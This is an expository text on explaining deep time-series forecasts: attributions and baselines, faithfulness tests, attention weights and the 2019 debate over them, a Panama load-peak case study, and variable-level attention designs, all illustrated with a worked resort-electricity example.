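# Explaining deep time-series forecasts: when the model looks, which inputs matter, and how they combine

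## Three questions about a forecast: when, which variable, and in what combination

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity over time, such as a region's hourly electricity load or a patient's heart rate minute by minute. Forecasting means estimating its next values from its past, and often from other series that run alongside it. Deep forecasters are neural networks that learn the relation between past and future from data. They are often more accurate than older statistical models, but a user cannot see from the network's parameters why a particular forecast is high or low. Researchers have built a range of methods to explain these forecasts. The best known show attention weights (the shares a network gives to different past moments when it averages over them), saliency maps (grids of scores for how strongly the output responds to each input) or salient sub-sequences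 (stretches of the past that a method marks as important).

Someone who asks for an explanation of a forecast may want to know when in the past the decisive information occurred, which variable carried it, or whether several variables mattered only in combination. The popular methods mostly show when it occurred. Readers can easily mistake this for an answer to the other two questions, and a small example below shows how misleading that can be.

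### The forecaster as a function of a grid

In *Time Series Forecasting With Deep Learning*, Lim and Zohren (2020) define a forecaster as a function that estimates the target series at each step of the forecast horizon, the period the forecast covers. Its inputs are past values of the target and accompanying series over a look-back window, fixed facts about the object (such as a sensor's location), and any variables whose future values are already known, such as the day of the week.

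A plainer picture is enough for most of what follows. Lay the look-back window out as a grid with T rows, one for each time step, and D columns, one for each variable. The forecaster f turns this grid into H numbers, one for each step of the horizon:

f : ℝ^(T×D) → ℝ^H

An input cell is one entry of the grid, the value of one variable at one time step. (Inputs with a known future, such as tomorrow's weather forecast, add cells beyond the last row.) A full explanation scores every pair of input cell and horizon step, which makes T × D × H scores for a single forecast. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) apply this scheme to a weather dataset from Jena with 24 past hours, 14 variables and a 24-hour horizon, which gives 336 cells and 8,064 scores per forecast.

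A grid of 8,064 scores is too large to read cell by cell, so practitioners add the scores up over time steps or over variables, and the choice determines what information they lose. Zhao and colleagues showed this with an artificial series whose target depended on two of eight variables, one active around time step 9 and the other around time step 17. A method that scored whole variables ranked the right two highest but gave no position in time. A method that scored blocks of time, with all variables in a block taken together, gave no ranking of variables. Scores for single cells recovered both the variables and their timing, placing the two variables' influence at steps 9.4 and 16.4.

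The variable that matters most for the next hour of a forecast may not be the one that matters most for tomorrow evening. On the Jena data, the same researchers ranked the variables by their influence on the first few forecast hours and checked how soon that ranking agreed with the one for the whole day. It took until hour 16 for a recurrent network, hour 17 for a Transformer (a network built on attention), and hour 2 for a simple linear model. These are single training runs, and on a dataset of electricity transformer readings the Transformer's ranking was stable from the first hour. *NVExplain* (2026) also aims to tie each horizon step to past inputs, and *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) gives the spread across variables and future steps as one reason explanation methods for classifiers do not carry over directly.

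That paper also points out that a forecast depends partly on what is in the window and partly on regular patterns the network learned in training, such as a usual level and a daily cycle. A grid of scores can hide the contribution of these patterns, which should not be credited to any cell in the window.

### Attributions, masks and baselines

An attribution is a number that measures how much a part of the input contributed to an output. In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) computed attributions for forecasts of the grid load in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. For 1 May, a public holiday, the holiday flag received a negative attribution because it lowered the predicted load.

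Many attributions compare the forecast made with some part of the input to the forecast made without it. A mask specifies which parts to keep and which to remove, for example "keep everything except hour 3". Most networks cannot run with missing values, so the masked values must be replaced, and the replacements are called the baseline. Common baselines are zero and the variable's average over the training data. Hertel and colleagues mostly avoided replacing values because the pretrained forecasters they studied accept shorter histories and missing variables. They still needed a reference forecast for the case with every input withheld, and used the mean load of roughly the past year.

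The choice of baseline can change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the function x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1), where its value is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), a standard gradient-based method gives each input half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the same method gives all the credit to x₂. Both results are correct, because the first decomposes the difference from (0, 0) and the second decomposes the difference from (1, 0). An attribution is therefore incomplete unless its baseline is stated.

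Adding up scores over the grid gives two common summaries. Temporal importance is a score for each time step or stretch of time with all variables taken together: "hour 3 accounts for most of this forecast". Feature-level importance is a score for each variable, usually over the whole window: "temperature accounts for most of this forecast". Hertel and colleagues combine the two by splitting past load into four periods and giving every other variable a single score. For one model, Chronos-2, the last day of load accounts for 22 percent of total attribution over the test year, the holiday flag for 4.5 percent and temperature for 3.6 percent. This summary is short enough to read, but it doesn't show which day's temperature mattered.

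These percentages are a global explanation because they are averages over a year, whereas the score for 1 May explains a single forecast and is therefore local. *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (2026) gives global explanations. It scores a variable at a given lag by how far the model's forecast distribution shifts after averaging out that variable's influence.

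### Three forecasters with one time profile

Consider a seaside resort whose electricity demand rises in warm weather and on holidays. Three forecasters each receive four hours of data on three variables: load L, temperature T in degrees above a comfortable level, and a holiday flag H that is 1 on a holiday and 0 otherwise. A letter with a number after it is a cell, so T3 is the temperature at hour 3, and hour 4 is the most recent. Each forecaster predicts the load one hour ahead:

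- P = 0.5·L4 + 2·T3·H3
- Q = 0.5·L4 + 2·T3
- R = 0.5·L4 + T3 + 3·H3

The other nine cells have no effect. Today L4 = 4, T3 = 3 and H3 = 1, and all three forecasters predict 8. The baseline is 0 for every variable, so we can blank parts of the input by setting them to 0 and compute the new forecasts.

| Input | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells present | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hour 1 or hour 2 blank | 8 | 8 | 8 |
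| Hour 3 blank | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hour 4 blank | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the holiday flag at hour 3 set to 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

Blanking hour 3 lowers all three forecasts by 6, and blanking hour 4 lowers them by 2. All three therefore have the same time profile, 0, 0, 6, 2, which correctly ranks hour 3 as most important.

If we then switch off only the holiday flag, P falls to 2, because warm weather raises its forecast only on a holiday. Q stays at 8 because it ignores the flag. R falls to 5 because it adds a fixed 3 for a holiday at any temperature. Someone planning for an equally warm tomorrow that isn't a holiday would therefore get different forecasts from three models with identical temporal explanations.

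The exact match depends on the baseline. With a temperature baseline of 1 instead of 0, blanking hour 3 would lower the forecasts by 6, 4 and 5. The profiles would then differ, but each would still have a single number for hour 3, and we couldn't tell from the 5 how much is due to temperature and how much to the holiday.

### Interaction and redundancy

The product in P is an interaction, a joint effect of two or more inputs that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Starting from a blank hour 3, adding the temperature or the flag alone leaves P unchanged, but adding both raises it by 6. Real loads probably include some interactions. Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, built a forecaster as a sum of components so that operators could interpret it. They concede that such a sum cannot represent a temperature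 effect that differs between weekdays and weekends.

Two inputs are redundant when they carry the same information, so either can replace the other. Suppose two thermometers A and B both read 3 and a forecaster uses 2·max(A, B), which is 6. Blanking either one leaves the result at 6, but blanking both drops it to 0. A method that removes one input at a time would therefore give both thermometers a score of zero. Trained networks show a milder version of this. In the TempShap experiments, Zhao and colleagues gave a forecaster two nearly identical noisy copies of one signal, and scores from removing one cell at a time captured only about half of the pair's joint effect. A common remedy is to use Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

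### Faithfulness and two basic tests

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it looks right to a person. It can easily be one without the other, because people judge plausibility against the world and the model may have learned something else. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed intensive-care clinicians two differing explanations of the same alert, and one senior doctor preferred the one that "fits with my ground truth". That preference is sensible, but it is evidence only about plausibility.

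Two tests are meant to measure faithfulness by masking inputs. The deletion test, also called comprehensiveness, masks the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) credits it to DeYoung and colleagues and writes it as s(x) − s(x without R), where s is the model's score for its original prediction and R is the part of the input that the explanation picked out. A forecast has no class score, so the forecast value replaces s. The keep-only test, or sufficiency, keeps the top-ranked inputs, masks everything else, and measures the same change. A good explanation should produce a large change under deletion and a small one under keep-only.

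In the resort example, one explanation is "hour 3 matters most". Deleting hour 3 moves each forecast by 6, and keeping only hour 3 leaves each forecast at 6, a movement of 2. The explanation does well on both tests, but its scores are the same for P, Q and R, so the tests confirm the time profile without distinguishing the forecasters. Testing the explanation "the holiday flag matters most" does distinguish them, because deleting the flag moves P by 6, Q by 0 and R by 3. A faithfulness score therefore supports an explanation only at the level of detail tested. Both tests also have the baseline problem, and a masked input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output can move for reasons that have little to do with importance.

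### Explaining a forecast and explaining its error

So far we have explained the forecast, but we can also explain its error. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats removing inputs as a general way to explain a model's prediction, its loss (the penalty for being wrong), or almost any other function of the inputs.

It matters whether we explain the forecast or its error. Forecaster R predicts 8, and 3 of that comes from the holiday flag, so removing the flag would lower the forecast to 5. If the actual load is 8, removing the flag would raise the squared error from 0 to 9, so the flag helped. If the actual load is 5, removing the flag would cut the squared error from 9 to 0, so the flag did harm. The flag's contribution to the forecast is +3 in both cases.

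An error also can't be explained until the actual value is known. Zhao and colleagues say this of TempShap, whose scores divide up the negative squared error, so a positive score means that keeping a cell reduced the error. They intend the method for examining past forecasts, not for justifying a forecast when it is issued. Examining past errors can still be useful, as when Triebe and colleagues forecast the load at more than a hundred points of one utility's network and split the utility's total error among them. Around noon on one Friday, the errors at the individual points grew, but the total shrank because the individual errors had begun to cancel out.

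### Who asks which question

Grid operators need to know which variables drive a forecast because they correct forecasts by hand, sometimes in a hurry. Triebe and colleagues, who worked with MISO, an operator covering 15 US states, describe the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the effect of temperature on load could be expected to hold steady while the weekly rhythm of commuting broke down. An operator who can see the two effects separately can adjust the weekly one and leave temperature alone. The ranking of variables can also shift when it matters most. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) reports that the previous day's load ranked first and air temperature third in normal conditions, but that temperature ranked first during extreme weather.

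A case from Hertel and colleagues shows that time and variable are separate questions, even within one forecast. On 7 January, the first working day after the Christmas period in Baden-Württemberg, the holiday flag raised the forecast and the previous day's low load reduced it. The forecast was too low. An operator who knew only that "yesterday" was important would not have known whether to raise or lower it.

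Clinicians also ask for both the variable and the time. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten doctors from intensive and emergency care for *What Clinicians Want*, which lists feature importance and temporal explanations as separate needs. Four of the ten asked for the variables behind the model's decision, and intensive-care staff also wanted to see the change in the patient's state that had led to it. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, ten of 14 clinicians wanted actionable data such as trends in physiological measurements. An explanation such as "breathing rate, rising since midnight" gives them a variable and a time together. These are small interview studies with people who were mostly imagining a tool, so they are better evidence of what clinicians ask for than of what would improve their decisions.

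Sometimes it is enough to know when. With a single input series, there is only one variable to consider. Someone deciding how much history to store needs to know how far back the forecaster draws on the data. In the German study, one of the two pretrained models needed at least two weeks of history to beat a simple rule based on the last comparable day. If the resort's data feed failed during hour 3, the time profile is enough to show that 6 of the 8 units in the forecast depend on that hour, whether the forecaster is P, Q or R.

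## Reading attention weights over time

Attention weights are the easiest explanation of a forecast to obtain, because the network already computes them to make it. Researchers usually display them as a heat map with one cell for each past time step, shaded darker for larger weights. Lim and Zohren give the standard argument that these weights show how much each time step counts, because an attention layer outputs a weighted average over time steps. This is true of the layer's output, but the forecast also depends on the values being averaged and on how later layers process the average.

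### The computation

An attention layer works on hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network's earlier layers produce for each time step. From the hidden state for hour t, the layer computes two more lists, a key kₜ and a value vₜ. It also has a query q, a list that represents the quantity it is computing, such as the next hour's load. The layer then takes three steps:

1. It scores each hour by how well the key matches the query: eₜ = q·kₜ / √d, where d is the length of the lists.
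2. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function: αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₛ exp(eₛ). Every weight is positive, and together they add up to 1.
3. It averages the values using those weights: c = Σₜ αₜvₜ.

Later layers turn c into the forecast.

If the four hours in the resort example have scores of 0, 0, 1.8 and 0.7, their exponentials are 1, 1, 6.05 and 2.01, which add up to 10.06. Dividing by that total gives weights of 0.10, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.20, so hour 3 is the darkest cell. Equal weights would be 0.25 each, so hour 3 has 2.4 times an equal share. This comparison is useful for any heat map because colour scales usually stretch to fit the largest weight. In a window of 168 hours (one week), an equal share is only 0.006, and the darkest cell may have a weight of just 0.02.

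Lim and Zohren describe two ways of using attention weights. Some researchers look at the largest weights for one forecast to find the time steps that mattered most. Others collect weights over many forecasts to find persistent patterns, such as seasonal ones.

### Merging heads and layers

The example has one set of weights, but a Transformer has many. It stacks several layers, and each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, side by side. A single heat map requires merging all their weights, and the merging method can change which hour comes out darkest. The table shows this with invented weights for the same four hours.

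| Heat map | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Head B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average of A and B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Head A traced through a lower layer | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| The same, counting the residual connection | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Averaging the two heads' attention weights moves the darkest cell from hour 3 to hour 1. The average counts both heads equally, although the next layer may multiply head B's output by a number close to zero.

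The last two rows concern layers. In an upper layer, "hour 3" means the hidden state at position 3, which the lower layer has already mixed with other hours. Suppose the lower layer built that state with a weight of 0.8 on hour 1 and 0.2 on hour 3, and left the other positions unchanged. Then 80% of head A's 0.60 weight on position 3 belongs to hour 1, whose total rises to 0.58. But a Transformer layer also has a residual connection, which adds each position's old state to the new one. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) accounts for this by averaging each layer's weight matrix with the identity matrix. With that correction, the lower layer gives position 3 a weight of 0.4 on hour 1 and 0.6 on itself, and hour 3 is narrowly darkest again.

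Multiplying the corrected matrices through all the layers gives a map called attention rollout. Abnar and Zuidema tested it on a six-layer language model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn, ranked the words by how far the prediction moved, and compared that ranking with the attention ranking. The rank correlation for the raw weights was 0.69 in the first layer but fell to between −0.11 and 0.29 in the higher layers. With rollout it reached 0.71 in the last layer. On a second model, which classified the sentiment of sentences, neither raw weights nor rollout correlated above 0.13 with scores from gradients.

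Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout is biased towards the start of the sequence in networks where each time step attends only to earlier ones. In a forecaster, that would be the oldest hours of the look-back window. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) points out that rollout also leaves out the value matrices, the normalisation steps and the ordinary neural layers between attention layers. There is no agreed way to merge heads and layers, but *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series* (2023) found that even simple merging strategies produced useful summaries of time series. Still, a published heat map means little unless its makers state which heads and layers they combined and how.

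### What a weight leaves out

Even with one head and one layer, a weight is only half of each term in the average. The three resort forecasters from the previous section make this easy to see, because we can rewrite all of them as attention models with the same weights. Let the values be 0 for hours 1 and 2 and 10 for hours 3 and 4. The weighted average is 0.60 × 10 + 0.20 × 10 = 8, which is the forecast that P, Q and R all made. They differ only in how they arrive at the 10 for hour 3:

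- P computes (10/3)·T3·H3.
- Q computes (10/3)·T3.
- R computes (5/3)·T3 + 5·H3.

With a temperature of 3 and the holiday flag at 1, each of these equals 10, and multiplying by 0.60 recovers the original formulas. The three forecasters therefore have the same heat map. The network combined the variables before the attention layer, so the weights don't show which one mattered.

Hours 1 and 2 each have a weight of 0.10 in this example but contribute nothing, because their values are 0. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the same effect in BERT, a widely used language model. They measured the length of each weighted vector, ‖αₜvₜ‖, as well as the weight (their vₜ includes the output matrix that follows the average). BERT puts large weights on the separator, a marker that divides passages and has no meaning of its own, but the vectors there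 are short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and close to zero for ordinary words. By this measure, the separators therefore contributed little, even though their cells in the attention map are dark.

A vector's length doesn't include its direction, so this correction still cannot show whether a time step raised or lowered the forecast. If the value for hour 3 were −10, the hour would lower the forecast by 6, but its weight would still be 0.60. This is a serious limitation for a grid operator who has to decide which way to correct a forecast, as in the German case from 7 January.

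The weights must also add up to 1, so each one depends on all the others. If a sensor fault removed hour 4 from the window, the other three weights would become 0.12, 0.12 and 0.75. The cell for hour 3 would darken even though nothing about hour 3 had changed. The layer must also distribute its full weight when no time step is informative. This may be why BERT gives large weights to separator tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements support an earlier suggestion that a large weight there works as a "no-op" that collects almost no information.

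Finally, a cell may reflect hours other than the one on its label. In a recurrent network, which reads the window step by step and carries a memory forward, the hidden state at hour 3 also contains information from hours 1 and 2. If the network reads the window in both directions, that state contains information from hour 4 as well. A dark cell at hour 3 could therefore reflect a spike at hour 1. Language-model researchers studied this mixing in 2019, and their debate over its consequences still shapes how people read attention in forecasting.

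### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They trained networks with a recurrent encoder followed by an attention layer to classify text, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

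Attention and gradient scores agreed only weakly for film reviews, with a rank correlation of about 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Replacing the recurrent encoder with one that processed each word separately raised the correlation to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from the encoder mixing words before the attention layer.

For the other condition, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. The resort example shows why this might make no difference. Hours 3 and 4 both have the value 10, so swapping their weights leaves the forecast at 8 while the darkest cell moves to hour 4. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights at random. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged, and often found them. For one negative film review, the original weights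 emphasised the word "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", and both gave a 1 percent probability that the review was positive. Detecting diabetes in hospital notes was an exception. A few telling words decide the positive cases, and moving the weights away from those words did change the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, so the weights were informative to some degree. But on each of their four datasets, removing the largest weight left the predicted class unchanged for more than 84 percent of documents. They then removed weights one after another until the class changed. In every model with an encoder, the documents where ranking weights by gradient took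 fewer removals than ranking by size outnumbered those where it took more by at least 1.6 to 1.

Their comparison of encoders matters most for forecasting. With a recurrent encoder, they often had to remove a large share of the attention weights before the predicted class changed. They had to remove far fewer with an encoder that mixed only neighbouring words, and fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the inputs about as well as gradients did. Attention seems to be a better guide to which inputs matter when the network has mixed them less beforehand.

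Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding of weak agreement but objected to the swapped weights. A trained network computes its weights from the input, whereas Jain and Wallace had replaced them by hand, separately for each document. The resort example illustrates the objection. On a day when the load at hour 4 is 2 instead of 4, the value for hour 4 drops to 5. The original weights then give a forecast of 7 and the swapped weights give 5. The swapped weights matched the forecaster's output on only one day, so they do not describe another model that behaves the same way.

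They proposed stricter tests. In one, they fixed all the weights to be equal and retrained the model. On a news classification task this barely lowered the F1 score, from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could hardly explain predictions there. In another, they gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights and 0.404 with equal ones, which suggests that the learned weights marked useful words.

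Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different weights. These networks matched the original's accuracy with clearly different attention, which supports part of Jain and Wallace's case. But the differences were smaller than those from changing weights one document at a time, and the adversarial weights were mostly poor guides for the simpler network. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what "explanation" means. Several different accounts can be acceptable if an explanation only has to be plausible and possible for a person to follow, but the existence of alternatives is a problem if it has to be the one faithful account of how the network reached its output.

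Later work has not settled whether attention explains a model's predictions. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed this work and found that the answer varies with the task. In one study it cites, changing the weights made performance much worse in translation and in tasks that compare two texts, but attention over a single text worked more like a simple gate. Another study found that established explanation methods agree only slightly with one another. That weakens Jain and Wallace's first test, because disagreement with a gradient score does not necessarily mean that attention is wrong.

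Bibal and colleagues also describe an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained classifiers to rely on gendered words while penalising any attention weight on those words. The classifiers went on using the words, but the words no longer showed up on the attention map, so an auditor relying on the map could miss them. The review leaves open how researchers should measure faithfulness.

Nearly all of these experiments used text, and few had a number as their output. The arguments about mixing apply most directly to forecasters that place an attention layer on top of a recurrent encoder, a design Lim and Zohren describe. The argument from alternative weights also applies, since a forecast for one hour is a single number that many different averages can produce.

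### A load forecast and its peak

Grid operators care about when the daily peak in electricity load will come. In *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026) used a forecaster of Panama's load to test whether the darkest hour in an attention heat map over the coming day explains the predicted peak, as a reader might assume.

Akamatsu and Yamanaka's network turns the past 168 hours of load into an image and condenses it into one vector, which is the query for an attention layer over the 24 hours to be forecast. Each of those hours has 15 known inputs: four weather variables at each of three locations, and three calendar variables. The weather values are historical records, so the network receives the actual weather for the hours it forecasts. They averaged the weights over the layer's eight heads to get one profile of 24 weights per day, and compared it with the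 forecast on the 31 days of January 2019.

The forecast's peak had a median error of 0 hours and matched the true hour on 51.6 percent of days. The hour with the largest attention weight was a median of 5 hours from the true peak and never matched it. The forecast's peak was closer on 27 days, the hour with the largest attention weight was closer on 2, and they tied on 2.

The position of the largest weight in a flat profile can shift by chance, so the researchers also measured how much weight fell on the peak hour and the hours on either side. If all 24 weights were equal, those three hours would hold 12.5 percent of the total. They held 1.16 times that share around the true peak, or about 14.5 percent, 1.11 times around the predicted peak, and 1.14 times around the peak hour from the same day of the previous week. Attention was only slightly concentrated near the peak, and no more so around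 the predicted peak than around last week's.

The profile was consistent across days, though. On average, a day's profile had a correlation of 0.83 with the mean profile. When the researchers replaced the future weather inputs with their training averages, the profile became nearly flat and the concentration around the true peak fell to 1.00. So the weights responded consistently to the weather, and someone judging the heat map by its regularity would have found it convincing, even though the weights did not mark the peak.

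They then trained the network three times from different random starting points and compared the runs on 30 days.

| Training run | Median peak error of forecast | Median peak error of attention | Days forecast closer / attention closer | Correlation with mean profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 h | 4.5 h | 26 / 2 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 h | 6.0 h | 25 / 2 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0 h | 1.0 h | 22 / 2 | 0.89 |

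In every run, the forecast's peak was closer to the true peak than the attention peak was, but the size of the gap depended on the random start. In run 2, attention peaked within an hour of the true peak on a typical day, so a team that had trained only that run might have reported attention as an explanation. In the main run, the distance between the attention peak and the forecast peak had almost no correlation (0.08) with the forecast's error, so it could not serve as a warning that a forecast was wrong.

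A single query produces the 24 weights, and the result feeds into all 24 hours of the forecast, so the weight on 3 p.m. is not specific to the 3 p.m. forecast. The attention layer also reads weather and calendar data, which may affect load hours later. Using last week's peak hour as the prediction was as accurate as the network's forecast on both measures, which suggests that the timing of the peak may come mostly from the load history. The researchers did not remove the weather at the darkest hours to see whether the forecast changed, so those hours may well have mattered for its level. Their result rules out one interpretation of the weights for one kind of network on one dataset, and they say that networks with a separate query for each forecast hour could behave differently.

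### The case for temporal attention

The deletion test checks more directly whether attention marks the right time steps. *NVExplain* runs a version of it on MOMENT, a pretrained forecaster, with attention as one of the baselines for its own method. For each step of the forecast horizon, the test replaces the top-ranked past steps with the dataset average. An explanation passes if the forecast changes by at least a set amount, and clearly more than it does when random or bottom-ranked steps are replaced.

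On weather data, attention passed for 54.2 percent of horizon steps, against 7.4 percent for a random ranking. It was modestly better than random on electricity transformer data (21.8 against 13.9 percent) and slightly worse on exchange rates and influenza cases. But on three of the four datasets, including weather, a companion measure showed that removing the steps attention ranked lowest changed the forecast at least as much as removing those it ranked highest. *NVExplain* describes this baseline only as normalised attention weights, so a different choice of heads and layers might have done better.

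Weights can pass a similar test when the network's designers build the attention layer for the purpose. *CVTA* (2026) reports that setting the three largest weights to zero raised the forecast error substantially and consistently, although its weights cover variables instead of time steps. The Temporal Fusion Transformer is the best-known design with weights over time steps.

Delibasoglu and Heintz (2025), in *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention*, built CrossScaleNet to make attention weights a better guide to which hours matter. The network processes the look-back window at several time resolutions. In ordinary self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the same input. CrossScaleNet takes the keys from a preliminary forecast made at one resolution, and the queries and values from the input at the others. An hour therefore gets a large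 weight when it matches part of the forecast, which connects the weight more clearly to the output. One attention step compares blocks of consecutive hours, and another compares hours within a block. The network then stretches the weights back to the original time scale and combines them into one map.

Delibasoglu and Heintz first tested CrossScaleNet on eight artificial datasets where they knew which past steps determined the target. In one, the target depended only on steps 71 to 77 back. CrossScaleNet's attention maps highlighted the right region more often than those of three other Transformer forecasters, though they concede that the maps do not always pinpoint the exact steps. On air pollution data from Beijing, CrossScaleNet was the only model whose attention map resembled the output of ShapTime, a slower method based on Shapley values. They judged both comparisons by looking at plots,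 and agreement between two explanation methods is modest evidence in any case.

They also ran deletion and keep-only tests, which give firmer evidence. Each cell shows the deletion score (higher is better), then the keep-only score (lower is better).

| Data and share of time steps selected | CrossScaleNet | iTransformer | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, top 10% | 0.167 / 0.591 | 0.132 / 0.724 | 0.101 / 0.677 |
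| Electricity, top 50% | 0.430 / 0.331 | 0.496 / 0.393 | 0.418 / 0.371 |
| Air pollution, top 10% | 0.373 / 0.484 | 0.076 / 0.674 | 0.139 / 0.550 |
| Air pollution, top 50% | 0.432 / 0.389 | 0.175 / 0.656 | 0.519 / 0.203 |

CrossScaleNet leads clearly when the test selects only the top 10 percent of steps, and it also leads at 20 percent. At 50 percent the results are mixed, and PatchTST is well ahead on the pollution data. The scores are hard to compare because each column is a different network, and a higher deletion score may mean that a network reacts more strongly to missing data, whatever the quality of its map. iTransformer is a weak baseline here because its attention runs across variables. The comparison also lacks a random ranking, which *NVExplain* included.

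The design sacrifices little accuracy. CrossScaleNet's squared error averaged 0.342 over the long-horizon benchmarks, against 0.332 for the most accurate competitor, which has no built-in explanation. But the weights on the map don't cover the whole forecast, because the resolution that produces the preliminary forecast has no attention step of its own and its output is also used in the final forecast. The map also has only one weight per time step for all variables together. For future work, Delibasoglu and Heintz suggest separating the target's own history from the other variables inside the attention layer.

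## Attention designed to point at variables

The attention weights in the previous section rank hours but not variables, because the network blends the variables before the attention layer. Several researchers have tried to fix this by applying weights while the variables are still separate. If a weight multiplies a value computed from temperature alone, it seems safe to read that weight as temperature's share of the forecast.

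RETAIN, IMV-LSTM, the Temporal Fusion Transformer and iTransformer each use attention to point at variables in a different way. Forecaster P from the resort example, 0.5·L4 + 2·T3·H3, is a good test for them because warm weather raises its forecast only on a holiday, so a sound explanation should credit both the temperature and the holiday flag.

### Separate weights for visits and variables

Edward Choi and colleagues designed RETAIN in 2016 for health records, where each time step is a visit to a doctor. It runs two recurrent networks over the visits. One produces a weight αₜ for each visit, and the other produces a weight βₜₙ for each variable n at that visit. RETAIN then multiplies the inputs by both weights and adds up the results. In simplified form, with a fixed coefficient wₙ for each variable:

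forecast = Σₜ Σₙ αₜ · βₜₙ · wₙ · xₜₙ

The real network applies β to a learned encoding of the variables, and the formula assumes that each variable has its own slot in that encoding. Each term in the formula is the contribution of one input cell, so a user can add the terms up by variable or by visit.

The visit weights are softmax shares, but the variable weights have no fixed total and can be negative. Guo and Lin (2018), in *Multi-variable LSTM neural network for autoregressive exogenous model*, ran RETAIN on air pollution data from Beijing and averaged its variable weights. They got 1.14 for air pressure, 0.04 for hours of snow and −0.42 for wind speed. Negative weights are useful because they can show direction, which softmax shares cannot. But the variable weights are not percentages, and their size depends on the units of the input.

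RETAIN's contributions can add up exactly to P and still give the holiday flag no credit. Suppose the weight β for temperature at hour 3 is 1 on holidays and 0 on other days. With α₃ = 0.60 and a coefficient of 10/3, temperature contributes 0.60 × 1 × 10/3 × 3 = 6 on the holiday and the flag contributes 0, even though the flag determines whether temperature contributes at all. This can happen because the recurrent network that produces β reads every variable first. Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019) make the same objection in *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, arguing that weights computed from blended hidden states are biased as measures of single variables.

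### A hidden state for each variable

Their answer was to stop the blending. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of its memory it keeps, updates and passes on. An ordinary LSTM has one hidden state for all variables. In IMV-LSTM the hidden state has a row for each variable, and temperature's row takes in only temperature readings. The network then makes its forecast in three steps, which the paper calls mixture attention:

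1. For each variable, it averages the row's past states with temporal attention weights. This gives a separate time profile for every variable.
2. From that average and the row's latest state, it computes a forecast μₙ for each variable n.
3. It gives each variable a softmax weight πₙ and combines the separate forecasts: forecast = Σₙ πₙ·μₙ.

The variable weight therefore multiplies a complete forecast made from one variable's history, and no later layer mixes the results. The other three designs all mix the variables earlier.

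Guo and colleagues built two versions. In IMV-Full, the gates for every row depend on all the variables. The researchers argue that each row still belongs to its variable because a gate only scales it, but a gate that opens only on holidays would store T3·H3 in temperature's row, making P's interaction look like a pure temperature effect. IMV-Tensor prevents this by giving each row its own gates, and it was slightly more accurate on the three main datasets.

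Even in IMV-Tensor, the softmax weights can understate the flag's importance. Suppose that, with the load held fixed, temperature's own forecast is 8.75 and the flag's own forecast is 1.25. On a working day the weights are 0.1 for temperature and 0.9 for the flag, which gives 0.875 + 1.125 = 2. On a holiday the weights swap, which gives 7.875 + 0.125 = 8. These match P's forecasts for the two days. The flag's weight on the holiday is only 0.1, yet switching the flag off would cut the forecast from 8 to 2. The weights always sum to 1, so the flag raises the forecast by shifting weight from itself to temperature.

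### From weights to a ranking, and the Granger comparison

Guo and colleagues found it hard to rank variables from the raw weights, because the weights varied widely between training examples. They used a corrected weight instead:

qₙ ∝ πₙ · p(y | variable n)

Here y is the value that actually occurred, and p measures how likely that value was under variable n's own forecast. A variable scores highly if the network gave it a large weight and its own forecast was close to the actual value. The average of q over the training data is the variable's importance, and the importances add up to 1.

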